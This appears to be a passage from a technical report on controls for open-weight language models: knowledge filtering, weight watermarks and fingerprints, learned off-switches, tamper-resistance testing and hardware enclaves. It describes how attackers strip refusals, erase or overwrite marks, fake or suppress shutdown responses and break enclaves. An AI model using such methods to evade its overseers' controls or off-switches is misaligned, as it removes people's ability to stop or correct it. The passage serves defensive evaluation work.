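These figures are far below those of Shilov and colleagues, whose filtered models resisted recovery for 85 million tokens or more. The difference probably comes from what each test counted as recovery. Glarou and Jaggi trained their models on web pages and measured recovery on medical papers, so an attacker could make quick progress just by teaching the model how such papers are written. Shilov and colleagues used Wikipedia for both, which left less style to learn. A developer who reports how many tokens a model withstood should therefore also report what the model could do by that point.

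### Giving the knowledge back to a key holder

Once the knowledge is gone from the model, a key has to bring it back from somewhere else.

The simplest key is a set of documents. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company hosting a filtered model could connect it to a restricted database for trusted users. The same idea works with open weights, as long as the developer or laboratory keeps the documents private. This approach requires no change to the model, and the laboratory can add or withdraw material at any time. But anyone else who has the documents can use them in the same way. The evidence that it works is also limited to questions whose answers were in a paper's abstract, and planning an experiment draws on much more than one paper contains.

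A separate model that has the knowledge would be more capable. Distillation leaves the developer with one, since the original still exists, and the method of Shilov and colleagues produces one just before the deletion. With filtering, the developer has to train one specially. It can't rely on fine-tuning the filtered model on the missing papers, because if 10,000 steps don't restore the knowledge for an attacker, they won't restore it for the developer either.

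A withheld module avoids the second training run and is smaller. Shilov and colleagues delete roughly 2% of each layer's parameters, which would be about 330 MB for Model V. *Policy-Masked Private Experts* (2026) describes a model that opens private modules only for authenticated requests. Like key-gated adapters, this design suits a server but not a released file.

### Facts suit removal better than skills

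Specialised facts are the best candidates for removal, because a model can learn them only from a small number of documents that a filter can find. Hazardous virology contains many such facts. Removal is more effective if the facts are also scarce outside the training data.

General skills are much harder to remove. Breaking into computers relies on the same programming knowledge as writing ordinary software, so a filter strict enough to remove the first skill would ruin the second. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* acknowledges the related problem that its classifier picks out text on a dangerous topic, which isn't the same as text that teaches a dangerous ability.

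No one has shown that filtering training data can remove a model's willingness to comply. O'Brien and colleagues examined earlier models whose developers had filtered out toxic and otherwise harmful text, and found that these models didn't consistently resist harmful fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones. They suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge but not for tendencies, which a model can display without any particular knowledge. For example, a model can write a threatening letter using only ordinary language.

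Model V would therefore still need its refusal. If someone stripped the refusal, knowledge removal would still protect the virology facts, but everything else the refusal covers would be exposed.

### Why removal cannot supply an off-switch

Removing knowledge can't serve as an off-switch, which has to stop a working model. Removal happens before release and affects one subject, so it leaves a key holder nothing to invoke afterwards. Withholding something that the whole model needs doesn't help either, because that key would start the model instead of stopping it.

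Distillation would also erase a silent off-switch already in the model, just as imitation by an outsider would. A developer who wants both distillation and the switch therefore has to install the switch after distilling.

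## Telling whether a copy still carries the control

Once modified copies of a model are circulating, the key holder may want to know which still have a working off-switch or refusal. If the hash of a copy's file matches the original's, the weights are the same, so the control is intact. But compressing or fine-tuning a model changes the hash, and a service that only answers prompts doesn't expose its file.

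Most research on copies of released models is about how to tell whether a model or a text comes from a particular release. Watermarks and fingerprints can do this fairly well under good conditions, but neither shows directly that a control still works.

### Putting the watermark in the weights

A language model writes by scoring every token in its vocabulary, turning the scores into probabilities and picking a token. The most common kind of watermark changes the scores just before the pick. A secret key, combined with the preceding tokens, selects a "green" part of the vocabulary, for example a quarter of it, and the program running the model raises the green tokens' scores slightly. Anyone with the key can then count the green tokens, which in this example make up about 25% of ordinary text and noticeably more of marked text.

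Watermarking text by altering token probabilities during sampling suits a hosted service. But as Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues (2025) explain in *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs*, someone with the weights can pick tokens from the unaltered probabilities, which leaves no mark. In an open-weight model, the weights themselves have to produce the altered probabilities. One way to do this is distillation, in which the developer trains the model to imitate a watermarked version of its own output. Any standard program that runs the model then produces marked text.

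Every copy of a release normally carries the same mark, so a mark in a phishing email shows that the model wrote it, but not whose copy was used.

### A watermark with a proof

Christ, Gunn and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Robust Watermarks for Open-Source Language Models*, put the mark in the output biases. An output bias is a constant that raises or lowers one token's score in every context. For a vocabulary of n tokens, the secret key is a list Δ of n random numbers, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation ε. The developer adds them to the original biases w* and publishes

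w = w* + Δ

To check a suspect model with biases c, the key holder computes the inner product

(c − w*) · Δ = Σ (cᵢ − w*ᵢ) Δᵢ

An untouched copy scores about nε², and an unrelated model should score near zero. The key holder can also estimate this score from text alone by adding up the Δ values of its distinct tokens. Tokens with raised biases appear more often, so the sum grows with the length of a marked text.

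Suppose an attacker tries to remove the mark by changing the published biases by some amount u. The score becomes

(Δ + u) · Δ = Δ·Δ + u·Δ

The first term is about nε², and the attacker needs the second term to cancel it. Without knowing Δ, the attacker can't choose the right direction for u, so the second term is as likely to be positive as negative, and its typical size is only ε times the length of u. Cancelling the first term would therefore take a change of length close to nε, which is about √n times the watermark's length of roughly ε√n.

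The theorem makes this precise. An attacker has a negligible chance of removing the mark with a change no longer than nε/√(log n). For 50,000 tokens, this is about 57 times the length of the watermark, though the result concerns the trend as n grows, so the figure is only a guide. The proof rests on several assumptions:

- The attacker knows nothing about the original biases beyond the published ones. To the attacker, the originals look normally distributed around the published values.
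- A model gets worse as its biases move away from the originals.
- For detection from text, the attacker changes only the output biases, and the text is varied enough, with many distinct tokens. The proof also uses some technical approximations about how the biases affect the probabilities.

Christ and colleagues tested the scheme on models with 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters, using responses of about 300 tokens. On the smaller model, they detected at least 80% of marked responses once the mark's strength, ε, reached 0.5. On the larger model, adding random noise as strong as the mark left detection above 80% for ε of 0.6 or more. Noise five times as strong as the mark prevented detection but reduced the quality score to nearly zero, from about 60 out of 100 for unmarked text. Weaker marks require longer texts for detection. With ε at 0.3, the proof gives no useful guarantee for a text with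 fewer than about 125 distinct tokens, and most of the responses had fewer than 100.

### Many models have no output biases

Xue, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *OpenMarkX* that a widely used software library defines the output layers of LLaMA, Qwen and Mistral models without biases. A developer using a scheme that relies on these biases would have to add them, and anyone who knows the usual design could find and delete them.

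This objection shows that the theorem's first assumption fails, though the theorem itself remains valid. The attacker knows that the original biases were all zero, so deleting the biases restores the original model exactly. The proof therefore offers no protection for most current open-weight models.

Bakshi, Rastogi and Pruthi (2026), in *OpenStamp*, avoid the problem by marking the unembedding matrix, which turns the model's final activations into token scores. The developer replaces the original matrix U with

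U′ = U + GSP

Here P maps the activations into a space where similar meanings lie close together, S chooses one of several green lists based on meaning, and G raises the scores of tokens on the chosen list. The published matrix has its normal size, so it has no extra part to delete. To detect the mark, the key holder calculates how much more likely a text's tokens are, on average, under the marked model than under the original.

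At a false-alarm rate of 1%, OpenStamp detected over 99% of marked texts of 200 tokens. After another model paraphrased the texts, OpenStamp still detected 91% of those from a Llama 2 model and 79% of those from a Mistral model, while the bias scheme detected about 72% for both. But the developer has to keep U private, because anyone who had it could subtract it from U′ and recover the mark. The method therefore can't protect a model whose unmarked weights are already public. The detector also gives no calibrated probability of a false alarm, because scores for unmarked text vary with its source. A key holder would probably need that probability to accuse a company of running a stripped copy.

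Xue and colleagues' method, OpenMark, trains the model and the detector together, so that the detector looks for the pattern the model has actually learned. They found that fine-tuning erodes a watermark mainly through tokens that the watermark disfavours, so their training makes the model less sensitive to such changes. The detector caught 92% of marked texts at a 1% false-alarm rate. When they marked three models separately, each detector flagged 91% to 92% of its own model's texts and at most 1.3% of the others'.

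### How marks fare when people modify the model

Gloaguen and colleagues applied common modifications to marked versions of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters. Compression and moderate pruning (setting some weights to zero) hardly affected the marks. After 500 steps of full fine-tuning on general web text, however, detection rates fell from 81–99% to 9–48%, at a 5% false-alarm rate. Training a small adapter on mathematics left most of the marks near full strength in general text, but they faded faster in mathematical text.

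Bakshi and colleagues similarly found that after a model was fine-tuned on instructions, OpenStamp still detected every marked news text but only 70% of the model's responses to instructions. If a hospital fine-tunes a model on its notes, the mark will probably be weakest in the notes the model then writes.

People also merge models by averaging their weights, and Scharff, Gloaguen and colleagues (2026) count over 40,000 merged models on Hugging Face. In *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging*, they simulate a merge at every training step:

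θ_M = αθ + (1 − α)θ₀

θ is the model in training, θ₀ the unmarked original and α a random proportion. The training adjusts θ so that the merged model θ_M still produces marked text. With one common merging method, this improved detection by 25 percentage points on average and by up to 51. Fine-tuning was still a problem, cutting detection from about 98% to between 15% and 25% in the subject of the fine-tuning.

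OpenMark's mark also faded. After 1,500 steps of fine-tuning on mathematics, the detector caught only 17% of texts at a 1% false-alarm rate. That is too weak to judge one email but could be enough to identify a service that the key holder can query repeatedly. Out of 100 independent texts, the detector would flag about 17 from the copy and one from an unrelated model. A rule requiring at least eight flags would identify the copy more than 99% of the time and misidentify an unrelated model less than once in 100,000 tests, provided the false-alarm rate really is 1% for the kind of text the service produces.

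### Fingerprints

A fingerprint is a trait that identifies a model, and the developer doesn't always have to plant it. The survey *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs* (2026) describes methods that compare models' internal activations or their responses to chosen prompts without using a key.

Fingerprints work best when the key holder has the suspect weights. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) tests whether two models started from separate random weights. It compared all 210 pairs among 21 open-weight models and identified every related pair. The tests still worked after long fine-tuning. A developer can therefore recognise most modified copies on a public site without having added a watermark.

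Identifying a model from its answers alone is harder. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) provides exact tests based on the developer's record of the training data and its order, but they require either a lot of text from the suspect model or retraining several models. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) needs little text because it identifies models by their one-token answers to a set of prompts, but false matches and missed matches each occur 7.3% of the time when the two rates are set equal.

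Developers can also fingerprint a model by training it to give unusual answers to secret questions. *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2025) reports adding up to 24,576 of these fingerprints to one model without a significant drop in performance. Each fingerprint is a small backdoor, so attacks on fingerprints are also relevant to learned off-switches.

*Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (Nasery, Contente and colleagues, 2025) studies a dishonest host who knows the method but not the secret questions. Its attacks broke eight of ten published schemes completely and evaded the other two in 94% and 65% of checks, while keeping the model useful to customers. One class of attack suppresses answers the model has memorised, without the host needing to know the questions. A learned stop is also a memorised response, so a host could probably suppress it the same way.

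### Tags that appear only on misuse

A trigger-tag is a signal that a model adds to its output only under a target condition, such as a request for a phishing email. The model still writes the email, but a mail server could detect the tag and block the message. Aremu, Baser and colleagues tested several designs in *The Fragility of Trigger-Tag Mechanisms for Misuse Detection in Open-Weight LLMs* (October 2026).

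In one group of designs, a monitor detects the misuse and turns on an ordinary watermark while the model generates text. In the other, the developer trains the model to add the tag itself, which makes the tag a backdoor triggered by the topic. A learned tag can be invisible characters, a statistical shift in wording or a fixed, marked response. The table shows the percentage of phishing outputs detected, with 100 cases for each combination of design and model. Ranges cover the models and versions tested.

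| Tag | No attack | Rewriting the text | Overwriting with another key | Ordinary fine-tuning | Targeted editing of the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark added during generation | 88–100% | 6–91% | 0–4% | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| Learned, invisible characters | 76–100% | 0–1% | Not tested | 14–81% | 7–45% |
| Learned, shift in wording | 61–97% | 0–62% | Not tested | 28–47% | 12–47% |
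| Learned, set response | 80–95% | Not reported | Not tested | 18–25% | 0–1% |

False alarms were rare for most designs, but the learned shift in wording wrongly flagged up to 17% of harmless emails. With 100 cases per cell, an observed rate of zero is compatible with a true rate of up to 3.7%.

An attacker can overwrite an email's watermark by having a model rewrite the email and add a watermark with a different key. This hid the original watermark and often left the attacker's in its place, so a detected watermark could identify the wrong source. The rewritten emails kept their meaning, and the edited models still wrote usable phishing emails.

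Aremu and colleagues assumed a monitor that never misses a phishing request, which makes the defender's task easier. Only learned watermarks are relevant to released weights, because someone who holds a copy can leave out a watermark that is added during generation.

Those learned designs are similar enough to a learned off-switch to serve as a warning. The targeted edit compares the model's activations on phishing and harmless prompts, and an attacker who doesn't know a secret trigger couldn't make the equivalent comparison. But fine-tuning on ordinary instructions doesn't require knowing the trigger, and it left at most 81% of tags detectable. The specification for Model V, the invented virology model, requires the off-switch to work in 95% of trials after a small fine-tuning run. A model may retain a short stop response more easily than a tag spread through an email, but these results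 are no reason to assume so.

### A mark and a switch can fail separately

A watermark and the control are usually separate changes to the weights, so a modification can remove one and leave the other. For example, removing the refusal direction can leave a mark in the unembedding matrix intact. Compression preserves most marks, but its rounding might break a signature checker. In either case, a key holder could find a strong mark in a copy whose control no longer works.

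A copy can also appear unmarked but still stop when ordered to. Fine-tuning on web text erases most marks, but a signature checker built to have zero gradients should survive it.

*A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (Xu and Sheng, 2026) provides direct evidence that a fingerprint based on a model's refusal direction can still identify the model after its refusals have been broken. The method averages this direction over the model's middle layers and measures how closely it matches the original's, where 1 is a perfect match. It identified the correct family for all 76 modified models in the main test. In two models whose refusals had been broken, the similarity fell to about 0.5, still far above the less than 0.1 found between unrelated families.

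Xu and Sheng suggest using such a drop as a sign of tampering. It could help an investigator decide which copies to examine, but it doesn't prove tampering. Pruning is a common way to save memory, yet a pruned Llama model scored only about 0.3 against other members of its family, lower than the models with broken refusals.

### Challenging a copy with a real trigger

The key holder can test a shutdown switch directly only by triggering it. If the suspect file is public, the key holder can download it and try the trigger on a private machine without revealing anything to anyone else. The result applies to that file, whatever marks it has. A refusal control is easier to check because the key holder only has to ask questions the control should block, without supplying the key. This also works through a hosted service, although a refusal there might come from a separate filter instead of the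 model.

Sending an off-switch's trigger to a service is riskier and gives a less certain answer. If the model keeps responding, the host may have removed the switch or filtered out the trigger, or it may be running a different model. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) lists possible substitutes for an advertised model, including a smaller version, a fine-tuned version and a model from another family. *One Token Is Enough* compared 34 pairs of providers that claimed to serve the same model, and in 10 pairs the answers differed by more than the paper's threshold for an impostor model.

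If the model stops, that is better evidence, since accidental stops should be extremely rare. But a dishonest host running a stripped model can fake a stop by using the same check that filters out signed orders to recognize the order and return the expected notice. The response to a secret phrase is harder to fake the first time the phrase is used, because the host doesn't know what to look for.

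However, using the phrase reveals it to the host, who can then stop everyone else's copies. Using a signed order reveals only that order, though others can replay it wherever it is valid. The developer could limit replay by making each order work only when the system prompt contains a particular random number. The key holder would choose a new number for each test, and a stranger who copied the order couldn't easily put that number into another product's system prompt. The developer has to build this in before release, and it doesn't prevent a host from faking the result.

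With a learned switch, the developer could plant many triggers and use up one per test. One model can hold many fingerprints, which suggests it has room for many triggers. If the developer trained all the triggers in the same way, a working one is reasonable evidence that the unused ones work too. But each used trigger would still stop every other copy that has it. Triggers that produce a harmless marker instead of stopping the model would avoid this, but they would test only the marker, and a host could remove the stopping behavior and keep the markers.

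## Testing whether the control holds

Since nobody can recall a release, the useful tests come before it, on the exact file that the developer means to publish. For Model V, the invented virology model, the specification sets the pass marks. The developer can then work through five steps, roughly from cheapest to most expensive:

1. Confirm that the key works. A signed order should stop the model and a valid key should unlock the refusal, including in long conversations and after ordinary compression.
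2. Measure false activations on ordinary conversations.
3. Measure how much performance the control costs.
4. Attack the model at each budget level in the specification.
5. Give the whole design, except the key, to people who didn't build it, and let them adapt their attacks to it.

Any repair changes the file, so the developer then has to start again from the first step.

### How many trials are enough

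The first two steps look for failures that should almost never happen. If each trial has a probability p of a false activation, n independent trials all pass with probability

(1 − p)ⁿ

Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the limit of roughly 3/n used to set the specification's 300,000 conversations. After 100 conversations with no false stop, the limit is 3.0%, so a tester can't rule out a false stop in one of every 34 conversations. The stricter two-sided interval that many papers use gives a limit of 3.6%.

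Showing that the rate is below one in a million takes about three million clean trials, and more if any of them fail:

| False activations seen in n trials | Upper limit on the true rate | Trials needed to show a rate below one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 3.0 million |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 4.7 million |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 6.3 million |

The tester has to fix n beforehand. Someone who keeps adding trials until the limit looks good enough will pass too many bad switches.

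A large test takes little computing power if the tester only checks whether the stop notice would come next, because the model then only has to read each conversation. Model V needs about 1.6 × 10¹³ operations to read 1,000 tokens, so one processor can read three million conversations of that length in about 33 hours, at a cost of $67. Finding three million conversations that resemble what users will write is much harder. Tests on English chats provide little evidence about how the control handles source code or Portuguese hospital notes, and near-copies of one conversation add almost no evidence.

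Trials are the main evidence of how often a learned trigger matches by accident. For a signature checker, they only catch programming errors, because an accidental match is too unlikely for any number of trials to measure.

The same arithmetic applies to the other requirements. A tester needs about 3,000 trials without a failure to show that the off-switch works at least 99.9% of the time, but only 59 to show that it still works 95% of the time after an attack. If the requirement is that an attack succeeds on at most 10% of guarded questions, a tester with 100 questions can pass the model only if four or fewer get a harmful answer.

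### What the control costs

Model V may lose at most one point on each general benchmark. With 500 questions and a score near 50%, chance typically moves the result by about 2 points, so a test of that size is too small to check this requirement. Measuring a score to within one point takes about 9,600 questions. The tester needs fewer if they give the same questions to the model with and without the control and look only at the questions where their results differ.

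The choice of test questions also matters. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) examined an updated model hardened with TAR, which rehearses attacks during training. The model had become oversensitive to harmless biology questions, did worse on a wider range of tasks than its makers had tested, and answered some harmful requests that the original model refused. Tests of Model V should therefore include harmless questions close to virology and harmful ones far from it.

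### TamperBench: searching for the strongest attack

Testing a control against a single attack reveals little about what an attacker with a budget could do. In *TAMPERBENCH*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) present a public toolkit that automates the search for stronger attacks. They ran nine attacks on 21 open-weight models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, including five versions of one Llama model with published defences. Six of the attacks fine-tune the model on harmful data, two fine-tune it on harmless data, and one optimises the model's internal representation of the prompt without changing the weights.

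For each combination of model and fine-tuning attack, a program ran 40 versions of the attack. It varied settings such as the learning rate and the length of training, using earlier results to choose what to try next. Each attacked model received a harmfulness score from 0 to 1, based on whether it complied and how specific and convincing its answers were. The team discarded every run that lowered the model's general score by more than 10% and kept the most harmful of the rest.

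At least one attack pushed this score above 0.74 on each of the 21 models. The strongest attack on 14 of them was a form of jailbreak-tuning, which fine-tunes the model on harmful requests with the same justification added to each. But it averaged 0.84, barely above the 0.82 for plain fine-tuning on harmful data. Smaller experiments on models with 32 and 70 billion parameters gave scores of 0.86 to 0.93, so being larger did not protect these models.

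The defences had little effect. The published TAR model lowered the worst score by 0.12, but it scored only 18% on the general test, compared with about 45% for the undefended model. Part of that gap arose because the TAR model often left out the letter of its answer, but it still scored only 24% when marked more leniently.

The team also applied seven defences to three models each, and none withstood all the attacks while keeping the model useful. Adjusting a defence's settings helped against a deliberately weak attack, with at most 64 steps and 2% harmful data. After adjustment, a defence called Booster cut a Qwen model's harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07. Against the full-strength attack, every adjusted version still scored 0.82 or more.

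Picking the best of 40 runs slightly overstates the danger, because the team used the same questions to choose the winner and to score it, so its score is partly luck. A tester can avoid this by scoring the winning run again on new questions. The search was otherwise modest, with no run longer than 1,024 steps. The $2,000 that Model V's specification allows for this level would pay for about 29 runs of 10,000 steps, the length of the attack by O'Brien and colleagues.

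Testing beyond the stated budget also makes sense. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More* (2025) draws a comparison with buildings, which engineers design to bear several times their intended load. Attacking Model V with two or three times each budget would show whether the control weakens gradually or fails abruptly just past the limit.

### TamperTest: scoring the whole attack

A model that resists for 400 steps and one that collapses after 50 can end up equally harmful. Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TAMPERTEST*, therefore measure the model every 100 steps during a 500-step attack and combine the results in a *tamper resistance integral*:

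TRI = ∫ Safety(t) · Capability(t) dt

Safety is the share of hazardous biology questions that the model gets wrong, and capability is its average score on three general tests. The published values imply that t runs from 0 at the start of the attack to 1 at the end. Four invented models show how the score behaves:

| Invented model | Safety at 0, 100, 200, 300, 400 and 500 steps | Capability throughout | TRI |
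|---|---|---|---|
| Resists for 300 steps | 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.40, 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.387 |
| Fails within 100 steps | 0.75, 0.40, 0.40, 0.40, 0.40, 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.261 |
| Broken, guesses at everything | 0.75 throughout | 0.25 | 0.188 |
| Capable, with no protection | 0.45 throughout | 0.85 | 0.383 |

For the first model, safety times capability is 0.45 at the first four measurements and 0.24 at the last two. The averages over the five intervals are 0.45, 0.45, 0.45, 0.345 and 0.24, and their mean is 0.387.

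The score distinguishes the first two models, which would get the same result in a test at the end of the attack, and it penalises the broken model. Its weakness is that general ability raises the score of the model in the last row almost to that of the model that resisted for 300 steps, even though the last model answers 55% of the hazardous questions from the start. Developers who report this score should therefore also give the two curves.

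Dahlgren and Muhamed ranked eleven models, and a small Microsoft model with no special defence against tampering came first with a score of 0.358. A Llama model hardened by disturbing its activations during training scored 0.321, and a similar undefended Llama model scored 0.316. The 0.005 gap between the two Llama models means little, because changing only the number of examples per training step moved the undefended Llama model's score by 0.022.

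TAR came last, at 0.145 in the results table and 0.161 in the text. Its average safety of 0.917 means it answered only about 8% of the hazardous questions correctly, while random guessing would score 25%. It had probably stopped giving answers in a usable form, as Hossain and colleagues also found. Every attack used the same learning rate, and each test had only 100 questions, so small differences in rank are unreliable.

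### Attacks that need no training

Someone who runs a copy of a model can often get harmful answers without any fine-tuning. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, a study from the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, tested this on three models: the ordinary Qwen3.5-9B, a 1.7-billion-parameter model whose developers had built safety into its pretraining, and a 1-billion-parameter Llama model with a self-destructive defence against harmful fine-tuning.

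The study tested safeguards meant to resist harmful fine-tuning against two families of attack. In the first, the attacker writes malicious standing instructions and the opening words of the model's answer. In the second, the attacker suppresses refusal in the model's internal activations while it runs. The safeguards remained brittle, and the share of harmful responses rose substantially.

*A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining* (2025) suggests which safeguards better withstand the second family. It compared ten models with and without their refusal direction. Models whose only safety training was in refusals were the most fragile, while those that combined filtered data, rewritten data and safety labels in pretraining were partly robust.

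These attacks take far fewer resources than fine-tuning, and Kuo and colleagues expect attackers to try them first, so testers should too. If a model fails against them, it has failed the specification, and the developer can skip the fine-tuning tests.

### How a test can mislead

Several hardening results looked strong only because of how the developers tested them. Qi and colleagues re-examined TAR and RepNoise, a 2024 method that pushes a model's activations for harmful requests towards random noise. They used the published models and attacks close to the original ones.

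One cause was the random seed, which controls random choices in training, such as the order of the examples. RepNoise's original test presented the examples in a fixed order. When the team shuffled them and ran each attack five times, the worst run at two of the three learning rates made the defended model almost as harmful as an undefended one. TAR had reportedly held hazardous biology scores near 25% against two attacks and 45% against another. Over five runs, each of these attacks raised the score above 60% at least once.

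An attacker can try again, so the control's worst run matters more than its typical one. An attack that works 30% of the time has a 70% chance of failing in a single test and a 17% chance of failing in all five of five tests.

Testing with only one learning rate causes the same kind of error. Qi and colleagues found that small changes to the training schedule could make an unreliable attack work every time, and Rosati and colleagues later found that TAR's resistance shrank as the learning rate rose.

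Testers can also count an attack as successful when it has ruined the model. When Hossain and colleagues removed their limit on how much ability a model could lose, the most harmful version of one Qwen model scored 18% on the general test, down from 59%. It no longer refused, but it would have been of little use to an attacker. Testers can make the opposite mistake with small models by concluding that their refusals held up better. After attacks, these models refused about as often as larger ones and had lower harmfulness scores mainly because their answers were poor.

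A model can appear to have unlearned something it still knows. An early TAR model scored at chance on hazardous biology when testers checked only which answer letter it gave the highest probability. When Qi and colleagues put the questions in the model's normal chat format and read its full answers, it scored above 45%. Fine-tuning the updated TAR model on text that contained none of the removed material also restored most of its score. Fine-tuning a RepNoise model on 100 harmless examples largely restored its harmful answers. Training on unrelated data can't teach a model hazardous biology, so the knowledge must still have been there. Fine-tuning on unrelated data is therefore a simple way to test any claim that a model has unlearned something.

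Averages and overlapping data also make results harder to interpret. TAR's headline figure was a mean over 28 attacks, 20 of which were variations on fine-tuning with one data set. Only two of the 28 were of the type that broke the defence. About 75% of RepNoise's test examples also appeared in the data used for training and attack.

Automated judges need checking too. After attacks, one of TamperBench's judges gave an undefended Llama model an average harmfulness score of 0.85, while the other gave it 0.76. *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining* had people label a sample of answers and then chose the judge that agreed with them best.

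### Testers who know the design

A fixed set of attacks becomes less informative once developers can train against it, so testers finish by studying the defence itself. Qi and colleagues did this with TAR by plotting the model's error during attacks. The error rose sharply in the first few training steps, which suggested that the defence worked by making early training unstable. They then designed an attack to avoid that instability, and it recovered most of the hazardous knowledge every time.

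Testers need the training code, a list of the attacks the developer simulated, and enough time to build new ones. Ideally, they have no stake in the result. Casper and colleagues, cited by Hossain and colleagues, observe that papers on defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps, while outside testers find that the best defences withstand several hundred.

### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

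A developer can attack its own model before releasing the weights, as OpenAI did in 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) simulated a skilled attacker who could spend millions of dollars on computing but couldn't train a comparable model from scratch. They applied OpenAI's own training methods to the larger gpt-oss model.

Rewarding the model for complying brought its refusal rate close to zero and left its general abilities intact. The team then trained it further in biology with web browsing, and in cybersecurity. The released model had scored zero on one set of questions about biological threats because it refused to answer, but after the attack it passed the expert baseline of about 20%. Testing only the released version would not have revealed this ability.

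On most biology tests, the attacked model still did worse than o3, a hosted model that OpenAI had rated below its "High" risk level. In cybersecurity, extra training made little difference, and the model completed none of the simulated network attacks without hints. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the attacked model did not reach the High level in either field, according to OpenAI's model card, and the result contributed to the decision to release.

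The test had limits. Wallace and colleagues used fairly little training data and did not put back the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out before pretraining. They also compared the attacked model with rival open models that they hadn't fine-tuned, which probably made gpt-oss look more dangerous. They found that the attacked model added little to what the best open models could already do, but warned that a series of such small steps could add up to a serious risk.

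OpenAI assumed that the refusals would fail and asked what an attacker would gain. A developer who claims that a control holds has to measure how often it fails and also determine what an attacker would gain if it did.

### What a test report should state

Burglary-resistant safes offer a model for honest claims. As Qi and colleagues point out, one common rating certifies only that a safe can withstand an expert with a limited set of tools for 15 minutes. A report on a keyed control should be just as specific, and state:

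- the hash of the file that the testers used, and any compressed versions they also checked;
- for each attacker level, the access, money, time and skill allowed, and how much the testers knew about the design;
- how many runs they made, including failed ones, and which settings and seeds they varied;
- the worst result at each level next to the average, with the number of trials and the confidence limits;
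- general performance before the control, with it, and after each successful attack;
- how the judge compared with human labels;
- which attacks the claim excludes, and whether the testers worked for the developer.

### Off-switches need their own tests

The experiments in TamperBench test refusal, and those in TamperTest test hazardous knowledge. Neither includes an off-switch with a secret trigger, so a developer who wants such a switch has to build the tests for it. In the basic version, the tester applies each attack, sends valid triggers to the attacked model, and counts how often the model stops.

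Choosing the strongest attack is harder. Someone who tries to strip a refusal can test the result by asking a harmful question, but someone who has a copy of the model without the trigger can't tell whether the shutdown switch is gone. A tester who runs 40 attacks and reports the one after which the model stops least often is therefore using information that a real attacker lacks. The report should give that figure as the worst case, along with the result for the attack that a real attacker would have picked, such as the one that best preserved the model's abilities.

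Attackers could partly get around this. If they know the developer's method, they can plant a second switch with their own phrase and adjust their attack until it disables that switch. The same attack might then remove the original switch. Testers who know the design should try this attack.

Testers should also try to forge a trigger, using the weights and old signed orders. Those orders should name a test deployment, so that nobody can replay them elsewhere. The developer could keep a learned phrase secret from outside testers by training a twin of the model with a different phrase and giving them the twin. Their results would show how well the method works, but the developer would still have to check the real phrase on the release file.

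## Hardware enforcement, key custody and disclosure

People who have a copy of the weights can delete a signature checker or block a shutdown command because they own the machine the model runs on. Putting the key in the chip, or behind encryption that the user can't undo, removes some of that power. But the public then gets less than an open-weight model, and the key holder gains more control over other people's computers. This makes it more important who keeps the key and whether users know it exists.

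### Encrypted weights in a secure enclave

A secure enclave is a sealed-off part of a processor whose contents even the owner of the machine shouldn't be able to read. A developer can use enclaves to distribute a model that nobody else can inspect:

1. The developer encrypts the weights and publishes the encrypted file.
2. A user starts an approved program in the enclave. The chip computes a hash of the program and signs it, along with a fresh random number from the developer, using a private key that the manufacturer put in the chip.
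3. The developer checks the signature, the hash and the number. This step is called remote attestation.
4. If everything matches, the developer sends the decryption key in a form that only this enclave can read.
5. The enclave decrypts the weights and runs the model, and only the answers leave it.

An ordinary filter becomes useful again if the developer gives the key only to a program with an approved hash, because leaving out the filter changes the hash. The approved program can also delete its key after a set number of answers and request a new one, so the developer can shut the model down by refusing the request.

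In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) propose chips built for this purpose, called flexHEGs. An extra processor would sit between the AI chip and the outside world, check what goes in and out, and encrypt any weights that leave so that only approved devices can read them. A sealed enclosure would surround both processors and their memory, and wipe their secret keys if anyone tampered with it. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible, but expect early versions to compromise on security.

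### How attackers have broken enclaves

Existing enclaves have a poor record against people with physical access to the machine. In 2018, *Foreshadow* extracted attestation keys from Intel processors using only software. An attacker with such a key can sign a false report that an approved program is running in a genuine enclave, and the developer will then send the decryption key to an ordinary computer.

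Intel fixed that flaw, but physical attacks are harder to fix. In October 2025, *TEE.fail*, by researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue University and a security company, described an attack that reads the traffic between a processor and its memory with equipment costing under $1,000. The researchers recovered attestation keys from up-to-date Intel machines and used them to undermine the protected mode of Nvidia's AI chips. Chip makers generally don't promise that their enclaves will resist physical attacks of this kind. For a released model, these attacks are the main threat, because every user has physical access to a machine.

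The flexHEG enclosure would also contain the memory, which should block this route. But a successful attack on a single approved chip produces a readable copy of the weights, which the attacker can upload. If each of 10,000 approved chips had a one in 10,000 chance of being broken in a given year, the chance of losing the weights that year would be about 63%.

### Chips that need a licence

A chip can also refuse to work without permission, whatever model it is running. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, describes a chip containing thousands of small circuits called security blocks. Each block does something simple but essential, such as routing data, and works as follows:

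1. When the chip powers on, the block has a usage allowance of zero.
2. The block generates a random 128-bit number, which the chip's owner passes to a licensing authority.
3. The authority signs a licence that is valid only for that number.
4. The block checks the signature against a public key wired into the circuit, then raises its allowance.
5. Each operation lowers the allowance by one. At zero, the block stops working and so does the chip.

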